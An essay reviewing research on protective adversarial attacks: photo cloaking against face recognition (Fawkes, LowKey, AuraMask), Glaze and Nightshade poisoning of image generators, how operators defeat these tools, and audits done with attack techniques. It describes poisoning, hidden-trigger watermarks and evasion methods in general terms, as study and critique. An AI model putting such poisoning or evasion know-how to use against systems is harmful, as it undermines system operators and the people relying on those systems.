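*Adversarial for Good?* appears to have drawn little response. One survey discusses it briefly, and several later works on the same subject don't cite it. Researchers, including some from the core of the field, have still built many protective attacks since 2021. These attacks can fool the systems they target, but a system's operator can often undo the protection by changing the model.

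### Who took up the argument?

The clearest response comes from Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), whose *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* surveys attacks put to beneficial uses. They date this line of work to 2020 and list *Adversarial for Good?* among four sample works. They describe it as a study of whether researchers considered their work's effects on society, and note that it doesn't review the beneficial applications.

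Al-Maliki and colleagues agree that most researchers don't prioritize such applications. But they call attacks "neutral tools" whose effects depend on context and intent, a view of technology that the 2021 paper rejects. This disagreement affects which uses count as good. In one of their examples, a company plants a hidden trigger in its own model so it can later prove that someone copied it. This may be a legitimate use of poisoning, but it protects the company's property and does nothing for the people subject to the system.

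They also require that a beneficial attack not introduce new kinds of harm to society, a condition the 2021 paper doesn't set. This condition might still allow an attack that moves an existing harm onto somebody else, as protective optimization technologies (POTs) can.

"Adversarial for Good?" attributes the turn to socially useful applications largely to the field's need to sustain itself, and little to changed values. By its account, a decade of research had produced defences that achieved little on real systems and attacks that posed no significant threat to complex systems outside the laboratory, which weakened the case for more research of the same kind. This motive is plausible, but if attacks seldom work on real systems, protective attacks may seldom work on them either.

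In *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, Agnew, McKee and six colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) made a case for resistance that is closer in spirit to the 2021 paper. They cite the POTs paper and the 2020 paper on the politics of adversarial machine learning, but not *Adversarial for Good?*. They judge a tool by whose consent it needs, what knowledge it takes, how fast it works and how risky it is to use. Adversarial attacks do well on consent, speed and risk, since a harmed person can use one alone and get protection immediately, usually without much danger. They do worse on knowledge, because most require programming and familiarity with current research.

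Agnew and colleagues also want attacks to do more than hide people, such as letting a trans person remove a former name from a dataset or model while continuing to use the system. They acknowledge that people could use the same tools to hide while committing crimes or to undermine beneficial systems. They see this as an advantage because it would stop a small elite from deciding alone how everyone else uses AI. This position goes well beyond the claim that robustness is sometimes bad, and it is harder to accept for a system that detects card fraud.

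By 2026, some researchers had reversed the field's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues call the person who alters a photo the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary". They do not cite *Adversarial for Good?* among their 215 references, although they cite the survey by Al-Maliki and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, five research communities arrived at protective uses largely independently. Zhang and colleagues' survey also covers tools for platforms and model developers, such as CAPTCHAs that keep bots out, so the "protector" is not always the weaker party.

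Two papers on protective attacks complicate the claim in "Adversarial for Good?" that protective research came "almost exclusively" from outside the core of the field. Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Hang Su, who helped organise the ICML workshop, co-wrote a 2021 paper on masking faces in photographs with adversarial examples. Dong and Pang also had papers in the sample that "Adversarial for Good?" studied. Aleksander Madry, a leading researcher on robustness, spoke at the workshop and later co-wrote a 2023 paper on altering photos so that image generators can't edit them convincingly.

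These researchers worked on robustness and also built protective attacks, but a few examples can't show how common this is. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a paper on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes a complaint similar to the 2021 paper's, that mainstream machine learning research gives only limited attention to adversarial methods that could help the public resist.

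### Can altered photos defeat face recognition?

The strongest technical challenge to protective attacks was a contributed talk at the same workshop. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools people use to alter their photos before posting them. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads.

Fawkes and LowKey both address the situation where a company scrapes labelled photos from the web and someone later asks it to identify the person in a new, unaltered photo, perhaps from a security camera. The company's software converts each photo into a list of numbers and finds the scraped photo whose numbers are closest to those of the new one. Both tools make faint changes to the posted photos that move their numbers away from those of the person's real face, so the new photo should match somebody else.

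Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each celebrity's photos as posted online and kept the other 30% to test recognition. For each of 20 people in turn, they altered all of that person's posted photos, and then they averaged the results. The tools worked against an ordinary model, which misidentified protected people 55–77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

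The researchers then tested how the company could respond. Because the tools are public, a company can run them on photos it already has. The researchers did this with half of the celebrities and trained the model to recognise the altered and unaltered photos of each celebrity as the same person. The model's error rate for people who used the tools was then no higher than for the average person. The researchers also trained a detector that identified altered photos with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, meaning that almost every photo it flagged had been altered and it missed almost none. Police could use such a detector to single out people who were trying to avoid being recognised.

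A company could also do nothing and wait for a better model. The researchers compared the tools with models whose developers had not trained them to resist either tool:

| Tool | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, July 2020 | The model it was built to fool | Every other model tested |
| Fawkes, April 2021 | Several established models, with 100% error on the one it targeted | MagFace (March 2021) and an adapted version of CLIP |
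| LowKey, January 2021 | All the established models, including MagFace | The adapted version of CLIP |

The researchers adapted CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021, to recognise faces. It was still vulnerable to adversarial examples, so somebody could have built a new tool against it. But a new tool can't change photos that a company has already scraped. When the researchers altered half of a person's photos with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, a model that the new version could otherwise defeat made errors only 6% of the time.

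The study's main argument is that users have to alter their photos before posting them, and the alteration must fool every model that anyone builds for as long as their faces stay recognisable. The company chooses its model afterwards and needs only one that works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race in which users can catch up with better tools. They add that most people have already lost, because one unaltered photo online can greatly weaken the protection and a company could use photos from before the tools existed. Someone who trusted such a tool might also post photos they would otherwise have kept private. The researchers conclude that people need legislation instead.

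The experiment was simpler than real surveillance. It used curated photos and only one protected person at a time, and the researchers knew of no face recognition system built on CLIP. But some of their choices favoured the user. For example, they counted the model as wrong unless its first guess was right, whereas police might accept a list of 50 candidates. The argument about timing depends only on companies keeping old photos and models continuing to improve, both of which seem likely.

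Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude evasion from this argument. In evasion, a person changes what the camera sees, for example by wearing patterned glasses. The operator has to commit to a model first, and the person can then adapt to it, so a protester could still evade a live system. But if the police keep the footage, they can search it later with a better model, and the protester will be in the same position as someone who posted an altered photo.

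The study also bears on the claim that researchers regard attackers as bad. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow the usual terminology, calling the user the "attacker" and the company the "defender", but remark that this is odd when the company is invading the user's privacy. They plainly sympathize with the users, so a researcher's vocabulary is weak evidence of whose side the researcher is on. However, the team also published code that anyone running a face recognition system could use to defeat Fawkes, and a technique can benefit operators whatever its inventors intended.

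### Is temporary protection worth having?

Later developers of these tools have mostly responded by promising less. *AuraMask* (2026) presents software for making face-protecting photo filters that look like those on Instagram. Its developers accept the criticism that such tools can't guarantee protection, but argue that requiring a guarantee holds individuals to an unfair standard. Security researchers usually assume that defenders have at least as many resources as attackers, which isn't true of a person hiding from a government. The developers borrow the idea of resistance technologies from Agnew and colleagues and suggest cover, time, deniability and protest as more modest goals.

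For example, an activist might post filtered photos under a pseudonym while an employer has an ordinary photo of them. An analyst who suspected the link could probably confirm it, but an automatic search of millions of accounts would be less likely to find it. If anyone asked, the activist could say they liked the filter. Protest can be worthwhile even when the software isn't fooled. Members of the Dazzle Club walked through London with painted faces to oppose police use of face recognition.

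The developers made 80 filters, and the best reduced the rate at which software matched two photos of the same person by up to 99%. The 40 filters that targeted several models at once beat Fawkes and LowKey on every model tested. The other 40 targeted a single model and were weaker against the rest. In a user study, people found the *AuraMask* filters more acceptable than Fawkes or LowKey, but the study included only single-target filters because the multi-target ones could distort noses or add ghostly features around the face. The most popular filter, an imitation of Instagram's "Moon", also performed best against every model tested, but participants saw only its single-target version.

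An operator can also counter the filters fairly easily. The software matched faces more successfully when both photos had the same filter, so the employer could apply the activist's filter to its own picture. The developers suggest giving users a large and changing choice of filters, but say the security of this approach still needs testing. Delaying identification seems a reasonable goal for someone who needs to stay hidden during a month of protests, but it is less useful to someone the authorities might still want to identify ten years later.

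### What about tools for artists?

Some of the researchers behind Fawkes went on to build Glaze (2023), which makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that an image generator trained on them can't copy the artist's style. Their later tool, Nightshade (2024), poisons pictures so that a generator trained on them responds wrongly to particular prompts.

Agnew and colleagues consider Glaze a success in some respects. Artists can use it without technical knowledge or an AI company's consent, and many have. It also started a dialogue between artists and its developers. But Glaze can't protect artists whose unaltered pictures are already in the training data, and Fawkes has the same problem with old photos.

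Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped test Fawkes, later tested Glaze and similar tools with Robert Hönig and Javier Rando. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), they found that simple, readily available techniques such as upscaling a picture could remove enough of the protection for a generator to imitate the artist's style. Core researchers had again engaged with a protective tool by showing how to defeat it. Artists deciding whether to post a picture need to know that the protection can fail, even though research like this can look hostile.

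Zhang and colleagues extend the point about timing to all the visual protections they survey. An operator can clean an altered picture, switch to another model, or detect the protective signal and remove it, and it can try as often as it likes. Yet most researchers test their tools against operators that respond weakly or not at all, which makes the tools look better than they are. Evidence from outside controlled tests is scarce. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to stop promising absolute prevention and to measure how much time and money an operator needs to remove a protection. By that standard, Glaze could still be useful if it made copying slow or expensive, but an operator can get around it by upscaling the picture, which is quick and inexpensive.

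Researchers also know little about combining protections. One photo might need to defeat face recognition, spoil a training run and carry a mark that proves who owns it, all without looking different to a person. The changes could interfere with each other, and a photo can hold only so many before people notice.

### From evasion to audit

Attacks can also reveal what a system does. In August 2021, a month after posting the first version of *Adversarial for Good?*, Kulynych won a competition that Twitter held to find bias in the model it had used to crop pictures. The model scored the parts of a picture by how likely they were to draw attention. Kulynych generated artificial faces and altered them to raise their scores, which showed that the model tended to give higher scores to faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The method resembles the search for an adversarial example,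 but he used it to expose the model's bias.

Twitter invited this audit by publishing the code and offering a prize, which makes it different from a POT. The case shows that attack techniques can produce useful evidence about a real company's model, but it doesn't show that outsiders could have obtained that evidence if Twitter had kept the model closed.

Kulynych has also worked on defences, co-writing a 2023 paper on the robustness of models that use tabular data, such as fraud detectors. This is consistent with his earlier argument, since most people would want a fraud detector to be hard to fool.

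By 2025, Kulynych had become more doubtful about attacking systems from outside. He gave a talk, *Who Owns Robustness*, at a NeurIPS workshop on algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate their actions or the data they supply to change how a system behaves. The volunteers in the POTs team's simulated bank, who took out loans to correct its model, are an example. In the abstract, he describes POTs as part of a broader ambition to use adversarial tools for good, but says such interventions face "fundamental limitations" because the arms race structurally favours the system's owner. For purely technical approaches, he recommends moving from evasion to audit.

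The POTs team had already worried about arms races, but this conclusion is stronger, and it comes from someone who co-wrote both papers. It also helps explain the results on altered photos. A protective photo has to keep working for years, but an attack used in an audit only has to work once. If it shows that a lender's model discriminated in March, the lender can't erase that evidence by replacing the model in April.

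Agnew and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier that although an audit can uncover a harm, the model's owner still has to act on the findings. Evasion doesn't require the owner's cooperation, so moving to audits gives up some of the independence that made POTs attractive, unless a court, a regulator or public pressure can force the owner to respond.

The evidence may also be open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues review ways to show that a company trained a model on somebody's pictures without permission, a use that *Adversarial for Good?* had recommended. An owner can make small changes to pictures before releasing them, which leave a statistical trace in any model trained on them. If the pictures are already online, the owner can test whether the model's behaviour reflects that collection. But a model might behave the same way because it learned from copies or similar pictures, and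 a company can weaken the trace by training the model further. The survey compares five tracing methods, all of which researchers had tested on benchmarks but not in regular use. Anyone relying on one in a real dispute would also have to settle who may run the test, how to report its uncertainty, and how the accused company could contest the result.
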